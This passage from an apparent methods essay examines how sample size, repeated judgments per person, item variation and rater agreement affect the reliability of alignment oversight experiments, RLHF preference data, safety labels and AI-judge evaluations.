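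*Replication challenges in linking personality to resting-state functional connectomics* (2026) reports failing to reproduce one such link and cites the need for thousands of participants. It recommends caution about the original analysis but does not conclude that the link is absent.

### When fewer people are enough

Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, accepted that studies of one brain measure at a time need very large samples, but disagreed with Marek and colleagues about models that combine many measures into a single prediction. Marek and colleagues had measured how well such models fit the people used to train them, and a flexible model can fit those people well by chance. When Spisak and colleagues shuffled the outcomes so that there was nothing real to predict, the correlation in the training sample was still about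 0.5.

Testing each model on people left out of its training removed the exaggeration on average. With this correction and a different algorithm, samples of 75 to 500 people gave replicable predictions for five of the six characteristics tested. The researchers used one high-quality dataset of young adults and warn against generalizing too far from it.

Both teams agree that small samples can be enough for within-person studies, which compare the same people under different conditions. Stable differences between people cancel out, and an experimental task or treatment can produce a much larger effect than the natural variation between people. Spisak and colleagues cite brain-based models of temporary states, such as pain, trained on as few as 20 people. These models gave large effects in independent samples, including one of more than 600 people from 20 other studies.

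Researchers can also collect more data from each person. *Longer scans boost prediction and cut costs in brain-wide association studies* (Ooi, Orban and colleagues, 2025) examines the trade-off between scan time and sample size. Up to about 20 minutes per person, doubling the scan time improved predictions about as much as doubling the number of people. After that, adding people helped more. For example, 200 people with 14-minute scans gave a prediction accuracy of 0.33, measured as a correlation. Increasing the sample to 700 people raised it to 0.45, while extending the scans to 58 minutes raised it only to 0.40.

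Scanning each person for longer reduces the error in that person's brain measure, but only adding people reduces the uncertainty that comes from which people are in the sample. Longer scans can still be better value, because each new participant has to be recruited and screened. On average, 30-minute scans were the cheapest way to reach a given accuracy, costing 22% less than 10-minute scans. An alignment researcher who has paid to recruit and train an expert faces the same choice between asking that expert more questions and finding another expert.

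Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, studied how the choice of participants and the timing of measurements affect replicability. Detecting the link between age and the brain's gray-matter volume in 80% of repeats required about 200 participants when most were middle-aged, but fewer than 100 when the sample was weighted toward the youngest and oldest. Measuring people twice, some time apart, produced much larger standardized effects than measuring them once.

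The same approach would be useful for testing Irving and Askell's conjecture that debate helps only judges above some threshold of ability. An experimenter could recruit mostly weak and strong judges, with few in between. The standardized effect from such a sample would overstate the effect in a typical group of judges, so the experimenter should report the gap in percentage points at each level of ability.

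### What carries over to alignment studies

Effects found in small studies tend to shrink when replicated because of low power and a preference for positive results. Neither cause is specific to psychology, so alignment researchers should expect the same shrinkage wherever both are present.

The contrast between Marek's correlations and within-person effects also applies to alignment research. A fairly small group can support the claim that judges do better with debate than with consultancy, if each judge tries both methods on enough questions and the effect is large. A small group is nearly useless for claims about which people make good judges, because those depend on differences between people. With 19 people, as in the debate study by Michael and colleagues, an observed correlation of zero between experience and accuracy would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.45 to 0.45.

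Measurement is often better in alignment research than in studies of personality or mental health. When a question has an answer key, the experimenter can score a judge's answers without dispute and can ask the same judge dozens of questions. These experiments are more like cognitive psychology, where half of the findings replicated, than social psychology, where a quarter did. The Open Science Collaboration suggests that cognitive psychologists' habit of testing the same people repeatedly may explain part of that difference. Studies in which raters say which of two answers they prefer have no answer key, so the comparison with cognitive psychology applies less well to them.

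Even a test with right answers can measure individuals poorly. Spisak and colleagues could predict every characteristic they examined with adequate power except performance on the flanker task, in which people respond to a target while ignoring distracting symbols around it. Each response is right or wrong, but the task ranks people unreliably. A judging task could have the same weakness if most judges get similar scores.

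The largest difference from psychology is that the AI system changes between studies. Tyner and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with a hypothetical 2009 study that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team replicating the study today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on which feature of the stimulus mattered to the original claim.

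The sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues poses the same problem, because it depended on a chatbot that was better than the participants but worse than experts. Repeating the experiment with the same chatbot, if it is still available, would test whether the original result was a fluke. A current model would answer most of the exam questions correctly, so participants could do well just by copying its answers, and a higher score would reveal little about oversight. Testing the idea behind the experiment with a current model would require questions hard enough that the model is again better than the participants but worse than experts. If that version failed, the original finding could still have been correct for the 2022 chatbot.

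The SCORE teams tried to replicate only positive claims supported by a statistical test, so their replication rates don't apply to studies that report no difference between two methods or that document a single striking case.

### A starting expectation for a new study

Suppose a new study collects 100 judgments per condition, each from a different person, and finds that judges are right 88% of the time with debate and 75% with consultancy. The gap is 13 points, with a p-value of about 0.016 and a confidence interval from about 2 to 24 points. A reader can use the replication record to estimate how likely this result is to replicate and how large the gap would be in a bigger study.

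The four projects together had a success rate of 46%, so the base rate is about one half. This estimate can then be adjusted for the p-value. In the Open Science Collaboration's data, the odds of replicating were 35 to 62 overall, 20 to 12 for p-values below 0.001, and about 14 to 51 for weaker results. A p-value below 0.001 therefore multiplied the odds by about 3, and a weaker result cut them by about half. Starting from even odds, a finding with a p-value below 0.001 has about a 75% chance of replicating, and this debate study, whose result is weaker, has about one chance in three.

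Adjusting for the p-value overlaps with adjusting for the study's resemblance to cognitive psychology. Cognitive studies replicated more often partly because their original effects were stronger, and a strong effect also produces a low p-value. Adjusting for the p-value alone is safer because every reader can check it. However, the factors of 3 and one half are uncertain because they come from fewer than 100 studies.

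The replication record suggests halving the observed 13-point gap to about 6.5 points. This is plausible because, by the power formula, a study of this size would have about 20% power to detect a true gap of 6.5 points, and its significant results would average about 14.6 points, close to the 13 observed. The factor of two averages over false findings and real but inflated ones. A reader already convinced that the effect is real could instead multiply by the 71% that Camerer and colleagues estimated, which gives about 9 points.

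The expected gap also determines how large a repeat study should be. For 80% power, a researcher who expects the full 13-point gap would plan for about 140 judgments per condition, while one who expects 6.5 points would plan for about 630.

Other researchers' opinions can improve the estimate. Camerer and colleagues found that peers' beliefs about which results would replicate were strongly related to the outcomes. Researchers who bet money on the same replications were very accurate, according to the Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018). A reader without a betting market can ask a few people who know the topic to each write down their odds before discussing them.

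The reader should discount a result less if the researchers registered their analysis in advance and would have published the result either way, because the published findings behind these rates were mostly selected for being positive. These odds assume a repeat with the same model and similar judges. The replication record gives no number for a newer model, so the reader has to judge whether whatever made debate work with the old one is still present.

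## Counting people separately from the answers they give

The calculations so far treated every judgment as if it came from a different person, which is rare in oversight experiments. Michael and colleagues collected 250 judgments of human debates and consultancies from a pool of 19 people, and Bowman and colleagues collected 400 answers per condition from four people. Someone who is good at catching a liar tends to do well on many questions, so a researcher learns less about people in general from that person's hundredth answer than from a new person's first.

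Biologists call it pseudoreplication when an analysis counts repeated measurements of this kind as independent. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, checked one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and found the error in 12% of its papers. He suspected it in another 36%, but those papers gave too little information to be certain.

### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

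To correct for repeated answers, a researcher needs to know how much the people differ. The usual measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC. Dreyhaupt, Mayer and colleagues (2017), in *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, define it as a share of variance. They were writing about students grouped into seminars, but the definition works equally well for answers grouped by person:

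ICC = variance between people / (variance between people + variance within people)

An ICC of 0 means that knowing who gave an answer doesn't help predict whether it is right, while an ICC of 1 means that each person is either always right or always wrong, so one answer from each would have been enough.

Even a small ICC can reflect large differences between judges. If judges are right 75% of the time on average, the total variance of a right-or-wrong answer is 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875. An ICC of 0.1 means that a tenth of that variance comes from differences between judges, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points in accuracy. In such a group, it would be normal to find one judge with a long-run accuracy of 61% and another with 89%.

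The design effect is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an average. When each person gives m answers:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

The effective sample size is the total number of answers divided by the design effect. For four people who give 100 answers each, with an ICC of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, so their 400 answers are equivalent to about 37 independent ones. The table shows the same calculation for other ICC values.

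| ICC | Standard deviation of people's true accuracy | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 1 | 400 |
| 0.01 | 4 points | 2.0 | 201 |
| 0.05 | 10 points | 6.0 | 67 |
| 0.1 | 14 points | 10.9 | 37 |
| 0.2 | 19 points | 20.8 | 19 |

Asking the same four people more questions barely helps. As the number of answers per person grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of people divided by the ICC, which here is 4/0.1 = 40. Even ten thousand answers from these four people would give an effective sample size of just under 40.

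### Corrections that need more people than the study has

The formula assumes that the researcher knows the ICC. Dreyhaupt and colleagues point out that a study with few clusters cannot estimate it reliably, and a study of four people has only four clusters.

One alternative is to calculate a clustered standard error directly from the data. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this for AI benchmarks with several questions about the same passage. The method starts with the ordinary variance and adds a term for each pair of answers in the same cluster. The term is positive when both answers are on the same side of the overall average. These terms roughly cancel if the answers within a cluster are unrelated, while a cluster of identical answers counts as a single observation.

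However, clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark paper that compares panels of language models, cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters. It reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, a test meant to have a 5% false positive rate has a rate of 8% to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) simulated small clustered datasets and found that a Bayesian model that accounted for the clusters gave better intervals than the standard methods.

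The simplest approach for a handful of people is to average each person's answers and treat those averages as the data. With four people, the 95% confidence interval then extends 3.18 standard errors to either side instead of 1.96, because four averages give only a rough estimate of how much people vary. If the four people above average 75%, an analyst who treats their 400 answers as independent will report a margin of error of about 4 points. With an ICC of 0.1, the typical margin from the four personal averages is about 23 points.

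### Variation between items

Questions differ too. If an experiment uses 12 questions and debate happens to suit those 12, recruiting more judges will only make the researcher more confident in a result that might not hold for other questions. Clark warned language researchers about this problem in 1973, calling it the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, found that psychologists still seldom accounted for the sampling of their materials. They recommended mixed models, which estimate variation between participants and variation between items at the same time.

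When n people all answer the same m items, the variance of the overall average has three parts:

variance of the mean = P/n + I/m + E/(nm)

P is the variance between people, I is the variance between items, and E is the remaining variance. Adding people reduces the P term, adding items reduces the I term, and adding either reduces the E term.

Suppose again that average accuracy is 75%, and that people account for 10% of the total variance, items for 20% and the remainder for 70%. With four people and 100 items, the standard error is 7.3 points, nearly all of it from differences between people. With 100 people and 10 items, it is 6.4 points, nearly all of it from differences between items. An analyst who treated the second study's 1,000 answers as independent would calculate a standard error of 1.4 points.

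Giving each person different questions removes most of the problem. If each of the 100 people answered their own random set of ten questions, the standard error would fall from 6.4 points to 1.9 with no extra answers. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, note that the ordinary analysis by participant is correct when no two participants share any items.

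Westfall and colleagues reviewed 100 brain-imaging experiments and judged that 63 should have allowed for variation between items. When they reanalyzed several public datasets, they found that the standard method had inflated the test statistics by 50% to 200% in most cases. In their simulations, the inflation was worst with many participants and few items. In earlier simulations, reported in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson found that tests which allow for variation between participants or between items, but not both, can produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate in extreme cases.

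An experiment that compares two methods can remove some of the variation between questions by using the same questions for both, because a hard question then lowers both scores. The remaining variation is in how much each question favors one method.

### The debate experiment: 19 people, 250 judgments

Michael and colleagues reported that judges were right in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies, with a p-value of 0.04. The counts that match these percentages and the p-value are 130 and 71 correct judgments. Overall accuracy was therefore 201 out of 250, or 80.4%. If the two methods were equally good, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.804 × 0.196 × (1/154 + 1/96)), or 5.2 percentage points. The observed gap of 10.5 points is 2.03 standard errors, which gives p = 0.043.

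If judges had judged 129 debates correctly instead of 130, accuracy would still round to 84%, but the p-value would be 0.06 and the result would no longer be significant. The paper's count of debates also differs by one, with 154 in the main results and 155 in an appendix.

The test also assumes 250 independent judgments, which Michael and colleagues acknowledge is not strictly true. The correction divides the test statistic, 2.03, by the square root of the design effect, which is the factor by which dependence between judgments inflates the variance. A design effect of 1.07 is enough to raise the p-value to 0.05, 1.5 raises it to about 0.10, and 2 to about 0.15.

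If the 19 participants had shared the judging evenly, each would have judged about eight debates and five consultancies. With an ICC of 0.1, the design effects would be 1.7 and 1.4, and the p-value would be about 0.10. But the two most accurate judges judged 36 debates between them, more than twice an even share, and got every one right.

This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats the judges in the two conditions as different people. Judges worked in both, so their general skill partly cancels out of the difference. Variation in how much debate helps each judge still affects it.

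*Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect* (Aarts, Dolan and colleagues, 2015) reports simulations of experiments of this type, in which every cluster contributes data to both conditions. When the effect varied between clusters and the analysis ignored that variation, the false positive rate rose from the intended 5% to as much as 20–50%. When clusters differed only in their general level, ignoring those differences made the test miss real effects that a better analysis would have found. So the independence assumption could have made the debate result look either stronger or weaker than it was. If the benefit of debate varied between judges with a standard deviation of 10 points, the p-value would be about 0.06.

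In the first of two checks, Michael and colleagues fitted a mixed model that gives each judge a general skill level and an adjustment for each type of session. The difference between debate and consultancy remained significant (p = 0.0487). The fitted variances imply an ICC of roughly 0.02 for human debates and 0.09 for human consultancies. The estimated variance between judges was about 15 times as large in consultancies with an AI model as in human debates, so researchers cannot safely use an ICC from one task to plan a study of another, even with the same people.

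This check eases the concern about repeated judges, but not about other things the sessions had in common. The model has no term for debaters, who came from the same 19 people, and a debater who is good at lying can affect every judge they face. The model also estimates the variation between judges from only 19 people, so the correct p-value could easily be above 0.05 rather than 0.0487.

The second check concerned stories and questions. If some stories were much easier to judge than others, results within a story would vary less than results overall. Michael and colleagues found almost no sign of this, but they had only about three debates and two consultancies per story. An ICC of 0.1 between sessions on the same story would be hard to detect with so few sessions, yet it alone would raise the p-value to about 0.06.

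Correcting for clustering cannot remove the effects of timing. The researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 but developed consultancy only in June, and some participants left or joined in between. When regular feedback sessions began, participants were experienced with human debates but still learning how to question a consultant, which would favor debate. Consultancy came later, however, so general practice at judging would favor it. Which effect was stronger cannot be determined from the data.

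Nor do the robustness checks separate out the sessions of the six participants from the research team, who knew what the experiment was for.

Debate plausibly has an advantage, but its size is uncertain. Even assuming the judgments are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 21 points. Repeating the study with new judges would reduce this uncertainty more than reanalyzing the same 250 judgments again.

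### The chatbot experiment: dropping one person in five

The experiment by Bowman and colleagues had fewer participants, and each gave far more answers. Everyone in a group answered the same questions. The published averages leave out the best unaided participant in each group of five.

| Unaided accuracy | Exam questions (MMLU) | Story questions (QuALITY) |
|---|---|---|
| Participant left out | 84% | 89% |
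| Average of the other four | 57% | 49% |
| Average of all five | 63% | 57% |
| Best result by the model alone | 66% | 67% |

Bowman and colleagues dropped these two people because the design needs participants who lack some knowledge or skill that the model can supply. They thought one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading, based on other dealings with them. They call the exclusion "a real but unavoidable selection effect".

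Removing people because of a high unaided score lowers the unaided average, which makes the chatbot look more helpful. Without the two high scorers, the chatbot raised accuracy by 18 points on the exam questions and 28 on the story questions. A person who already scores 84% can gain at most 16 points, so including that person must lower the average gain. If the chatbot did nothing for either high scorer, including them would reduce the average gains to 15 and 23 points. The chatbot would still have helped on average unless it made these two people much less accurate.

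The exclusion is a bigger problem for the claim that ordinary participants score well below the model. With all five people included, the unaided average on the exam questions is only 3 points below the model's best result. That average is also very uncertain. Even if the other four people had all scored 57%, the 95% confidence interval for the five-person average would run from about 48% to 77%. For the story questions, the same calculation gives 34% to 79%.

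These figures imply an ICC of at least 0.05 for the exam questions and 0.12 for the story questions. Leaving out the high scorers therefore also makes people look more alike than the recruits were, so a reader who estimated the ICC from the remaining four would set the design effect too low. A researcher who needs participants below a certain level can avoid both problems by screening them on separate questions before the experiment.

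Chance differences in question difficulty are a smaller concern here. The 100 questions answered with the chatbot and the 100 answered without it were different random samples, so one set may have been harder than the other. If differences between questions account for 20% of the variance, this could shift the measured gain by about 6 points in either direction, much less than the reported gains.

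The order of the two conditions could also matter, because participants always worked with the chatbot first. Bowman and colleagues note that any learning would improve the later, unaided scores and make the gain look smaller. Boredom or fatigue after the first hundred questions would lower those scores and make the gain look larger.

### The defense of small samples

Some psychologists question the usual advice to recruit more people. Smith and Little (2018), in *Small is beautiful*, argue that many of psychology's most durable findings came from very few participants who each completed a great many trials. Hermann Ebbinghaus, for example, worked out how memory fades over time by testing only himself. Papers in vision science often report two or three observers, many of them members of the laboratory, and Smith and Little see no sign in that field of the replication failures found elsewhere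 in psychology.

Smith and Little argue that each person in such a study is a separate experiment. If a researcher collects enough trials to establish an effect in one person, and then finds it in a second and a third, the study contains two replications. The design effect does not count against this argument, because it measures the uncertainty in a population average, which Smith and Little are usually not trying to estimate.

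Averages can also hide what individuals do. Smith and Little give the example of people who learn a task through sudden insight, each at a different moment. Each person's performance jumps, but the group average rises smoothly, as if everyone had learned gradually. An average gain of 10 points from debate could mean that every judge gained 10 points, or that half gained 20 and the rest gained nothing. The difference matters to a developer who can choose and train judges.

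The usual objection is that three observers cannot represent a population. Ince, Paton and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian inference of population prevalence*, answer it by changing the quantity to estimate. They test each participant separately, count how many show a significant effect, and use that count to estimate prevalence, the proportion of the population that would show the effect in the same experiment. If the prevalence is γ and each individual test has a false positive rate of α, the expected share of significant participants is:

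θ = γ + (1 − γ) × α

Even if nobody has the effect, one person in 20 will appear to show it on a test with a 5% false positive rate. The method allows for these false positives and gives a range of plausible values for γ.

Under this approach, a few people who each show an effect consistently can be strong evidence. If nobody in the population had the effect, at least two of five people would pass a 5% test about 2.3% of the time, and at least three of five about 0.12% of the time. The paper gives smaller probabilities for these two cases, but its figures are for at least three and at least four people passing.

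Estimating prevalence can also detect effects that cancel out in an average. In one simulation by Ince and colleagues, the effect was positive for some people and negative for others, and the true average was zero. A test of the average correctly found no effect. Tests of each person found an effect in 32 of 50, which gave an estimated prevalence of 62%, with a range from 47% to 76%. An oversight method that helps some judges and misleads others would produce the same pattern, and its effects would not show up in an analysis of average accuracy.

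The estimates are still imprecise for small groups. Ince, Kay and Schyns (2022), in *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science*, show that a researcher has to find the effect in 4 of 5 people, 6 of 10, 10 of 20 or 22 of 50 before the lower end of a 96% interval for prevalence reaches at least 25%.

*How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?*, a tutorial on power analysis, argues that underpowered studies mostly produce missed effects and false positives, even when the topic is expensive or the population is small, and that researchers should stop making excuses for them. This is right for studies with few people and few answers from each. Smith and Little defend a different design, in which each person completes enough trials to give the researcher high power to detect an effect in that person.

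### When the defense applies to oversight experiments

An alignment study can use this defense only if it has enough answers from each person. Michael and colleagues had too few. With eight debates and five consultancies, a judge's scores in the two formats would have to differ by roughly 44 points for the difference to be significant, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about any individual judge. Its claim has to rest on the average across judges, so the number of judges matters.

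Bowman and colleagues came much closer. With 100 questions in each condition, a test on one participant has about 80% power to detect a gain from 57% to 75%, and is almost certain to detect a gain from 49% to 77%. If all four people in a group showed a significant gain, the prevalence method would give a 96% probability that at least half of the population would too. If the fifth person belonged in the count and showed no gain, that lower limit would fall from half to about 36%. The method assumes a random sample, so it does not correct for dropping the people least likely to benefit.

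Most studies of this kind cannot detect smaller effects. Detecting a gain from 75% to 85% in a single judge takes about 250 judgments per condition. Five judges would therefore need 2,500 sessions in total across two conditions, about six times the 413 that Michael and colleagues collected in their whole experiment, including the sessions with AI debaters and consultants.

The trials must also be repeatable with the same person. Smith and Little require that one trial should not strongly affect the next, and Ince and colleagues warn that it may be hard to collect enough data from each person when an effect depends on novelty or learning. Multiple-choice questions with an answer key mostly meet this condition. Debates about a story meet it only if the judge doesn't already know the story, so Michael and colleagues let each person judge only one question per story. A study of whether AI helps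 novices learn laboratory work cannot meet it, because people who have learned the work are no longer novices.

Vision scientists can also rely on people being alike. Smith and Little quote the vision scientist John Ross, who attributes the small samples in his field partly to the small differences between observers. Judges vary more. On the same story questions, four people averaged 49% unaided and a fifth scored 89%. Before generalizing from three consistent judges, a researcher should therefore ask how they were chosen, because three debate champions may agree with each other but not with other people.

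The defense is strongest when the participants resemble the people who would do the work in practice. Smith and Little prefer trained observers, because performance varies most when people are new to a task. Michael and colleagues gave judges feedback after every debate to see how well debate works once everyone has adapted to it. A developer that plans to employ a small, trained team of overseers would learn more from a dozen practiced judges with several hundred judgments each than from a thousand members of the public who each judge one debate. The larger group is the better sample if the developer plans to collect ratings from whoever signs up.

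## Checking the raters behind preference data and safety labels

Developers use human ratings to train models as well as to study them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a few dozen raters can influence every answer a model gives.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how this worked for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers and then ranked four to nine model outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, which gives any output a score r. Training adjusts the scores to fit this formula:

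probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

For example, if A scores 2 points higher than B, the formula predicts that a rater will prefer A 88% of the time. In the last stage, OpenAI used these scores to train InstructGPT on about 31,000 prompts that had no human ratings.

Quirks in the ratings can spread the same way. When asked a simple question, InstructGPT sometimes replied that there was no single answer and listed several. The researchers suspected this was partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what the model knows.

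Rankings also have a version of the repeated-answers problem. One ranking of nine outputs gives 36 pairs, all from one person's view of one prompt. When the researchers shuffled these pairs into the data as if they were separate, the reward model overfitted, so they grouped all the pairs from each prompt together.

Most comparisons had only one rater each, to limit cost. Of the 19 raters who answered a survey about themselves, most were under 35 and came from the United States or Southeast Asia. Readers need details like these from any developer: how many people rated, how the developer chose and instructed them, and how many people saw each item.

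### Measuring agreement

The simplest check on a group of raters is percent agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters label 100 outputs:

| | Rater B: safe | Rater B: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: safe | 90 | 4 |
| Rater A: unsafe | 4 | 2 |

They agree on 92% of the outputs. But each rater calls 94% of them safe, so two people labeling at random at those rates would agree 0.94² + 0.06² = 88.7% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

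kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.92 − 0.887)/(1 − 0.887), or 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. If the raters had agreed on 46 safe and 46 unsafe outputs, with the same eight disagreements, kappa would be 0.84. For a safety dataset, the low value is a justified warning, because the raters agreed on only two of the ten outputs that either one flagged.

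Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. In this example it is also 0.29. Unlike Cohen's kappa, it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. On an ordered scale, it can also count ratings that are close together as a smaller disagreement than ratings that are far apart. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) cites a usual minimum of 0.67 for tentative conclusions but doesn't apply it strictly to subjective ratings, where people may disagree without anyone being wrong.

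Agreement also gives a rough idea of how much to trust a single label. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters who compared two summaries agreed 72% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Suppose one summary is always better and each rater independently picks it with probability a. Two raters then agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², which equals 0.72 when a is about 0.83, so about one label in six would be wrong.

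If the researchers were as accurate as the raters, the majority vote of three raters should agree with a researcher about 78% of the time. It agreed 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single rater. This fits the assumption of random error, but it doesn't prove that one summary in each pair was actually better, because the agreement figures would be the same if people's tastes were split 83 to 17 on every pair.

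### Careless raters and real disagreement

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected enough ratings per item to study disagreement directly. In the part of the dataset that most later work uses, 123 people in the United States each judged the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Most labeling projects use three to five raters per item. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters (15%) for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

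Agreement was low in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025), with an alpha of 0.24 across all 123 raters. The majority of raters disagreed with the company's safety experts on 34% of the conversations. The experts chose unsafe and the majority chose safe in 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. The experts also write the guidelines for raters, so this gap could mean that the raters missed real harms or that the experts apply a stricter standard than the public.

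Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, separate three causes of disagreement that need different remedies. Raters may misunderstand the task, the policy may be unclear, or people may have different values. To find out which applies, the researchers fitted a small set of rules, such as "unsafe if the model changes the subject after a false claim," to each rater's labels and compared these with rules fitted to the expert labels.

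Some raters misread the task and marked a conversation unsafe because the user said something harmful, even when the chatbot replied safely. Others thought it unsafe for a chatbot to change the subject instead of refusing, or to ask a follow-up question about a harmful topic, and the policy did not clearly cover either case. Better instructions would fix the misreading, but the other two cases require a decision about the policy. All three patterns make raters stricter than the experts, so they cannot explain the much larger number of conversations in which the raters were more lenient.

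Differences between groups are harder to establish. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García et al., 2023) describes a conversation in which a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot answered cheerfully. About 70% of the 23 Black raters called the conversation unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Taken alone, the difference is significant (p ≈ 0.02), although its confidence interval runs from about 7 to 60 percentage points. But if the two groups had identical views, about 17 of the study's 350 conversations would still show a significant difference by chance. The subject of this conversation makes a real difference between the groups plausible, but the result is weak evidence about safety ratings in general.

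Across 252 raters and 1,340 conversations, Homan and colleagues found no clear difference by race or ethnicity alone, but larger differences for combinations of characteristics. For example, East Asian women were much less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe. However, the study had only 24 Asian raters outside the South Asian group, counting both men and women, so a few unusual people could produce such a result. The paper also reports a strong effect of age, but gives opposite directions for it in the text and a figure caption.

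A developer who wants to represent different views may learn little about raters' views from demographic quotas alone. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites earlier work in which raters' individual behavior or moral values predicted their safety labels better than demographics did. It still treats demographics as a useful substitute for information about values, which is expensive to collect.

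Hiring experts does not remove the problem either. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes experts' disagreement about the safety of mental-health chatbots to their different professional frameworks and norms.

### More items or more raters per item

A researcher who can afford 1,000 ratings can collect one on each of 1,000 items or 100 on each of ten. Spreading the ratings across many items is usually better for estimating a model's average score or training a reward model, because it covers more content. Measuring how much people disagree about an item, or scoring that item reliably, requires repeated ratings of it.

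The number needed depends on what people are rating. Müller and colleagues had 124 crowd workers rate 200 conversations about movie recommendations. They estimated the reliability of a single rating, meaning the share of all variation that comes from differences between the conversations. It was 0.30 for the accuracy of the recommendations and 0.12 for how human the recommender seemed. If r is the reliability of one rating, the average of k ratings has a reliability of:

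kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

A researcher would need about seven raters per conversation for accuracy and 22 for humanness to reach a reliability of 0.75, which Müller and colleagues treat as the threshold for good. Asking each rater more questions would not make up for having too few raters, because many of the 18 qualities the workers scored were correlated, as if each worker had formed one overall impression and repeated it.

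Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, used DICES to simulate the choice between rating more conversations and getting more ratings for each. They drew ratings from the dataset to represent human opinion, then simulated two models. Model A's labels came from a new draw of raters for the same conversations. They produced Model B's labels the same way, but then randomly changed some of them (30% in the main results). They looked for the smallest number of ratings needed to show that A was better than B, and the best way to divide those ratings between conversations and raters.

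They ran the simulation two ways. The first drew new raters for every conversation, as if nobody rated more than one. The second kept the same raters throughout, so a strict rater was strict on every conversation.

| How the simulation compares a model with people | Ratings needed | Best raters per item, new raters each time | Best raters per item, same raters throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error in the share of raters choosing each label | 1,000 | 40 | 100 |
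| Accuracy in matching the most common label | 5,000 | 40 | 40 |

Keeping the same raters weakened the evidence for both measures, with the p-value for accuracy rising from 0.019 to 0.045. For mean absolute error, it also raised the best number of raters per item from 40 to 100, the largest number Pandita and colleagues tried, so the true optimum could be higher. Researchers can make this correction only if a dataset records which person gave each rating, and many public datasets do not.

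At 100 ratings per item, 1,000 ratings cover only ten conversations, which may be too few for a good safety test. The simulated errors in Model B were equally likely in every conversation, so any ten conversations would reveal them. A real model might fail only on medical questions, and ten conversations could easily include none. The simulation supports using far more than five raters per item when the aim is to match the range of human opinion, but it gives little guidance on how many kinds of conversation to include.

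### Checking an AI judge against people

Many researchers now have a language model do the rating. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) cites a review of text-generation papers in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used an AI judge explicitly checked it against human judgment.

Their own check used 10 human raters per sentence for sentiment and 15 for toxicity. They tested ten models as judges, with different prompts and rating scales. On a seven-point scale, the judges' average scores differed from the human averages by only 0.11 points, but errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. For toxicity, 83% of the judge setups were off by more than half a point on a typical sentence, compared with 3% for sentiment. The human raters also agreed less about toxicity (alpha of 0.68, compared with 0.86 for sentiment), so some of the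 extra error may be because toxicity is harder to judge.

In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether AI judges agree with people about which chatbot is better. In this preregistered study, five AI judges from three companies reviewed 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The comparisons covered nine chatbots in 33 pairings.

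Agreement on individual comparisons was low, with a median kappa of 0.22, partly because of the study's design. The researchers had removed human votes that declared a tie, but the judges could still declare one. They did so 12% to 22% of the time, and each tie counted as a disagreement. Each comparison also had only one human vote. If a single vote is right about 83% of the time, as in the summary example, even a perfect judge would match it only about 83% of the time.

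Rankings average out much of this noise, but they also depended on the judge. Kendall's tau measures how similar two rankings are, from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). Tau between the judges' rankings and the human ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, with a median of 0.67. The researchers had predicted more than 0.8.

Han and Kim also measured how many human votes it takes to identify the preferred chatbot. They looked at the 23 pairings in which people chose one chatbot at least 60% of the time. For each, they repeatedly drew samples of 25, 50 or 100 votes and found the smallest size at which 95% of samples favored the same chatbot as the full set of votes. That size was 25 votes for 15 pairings, 50 for seven and 100 for one.

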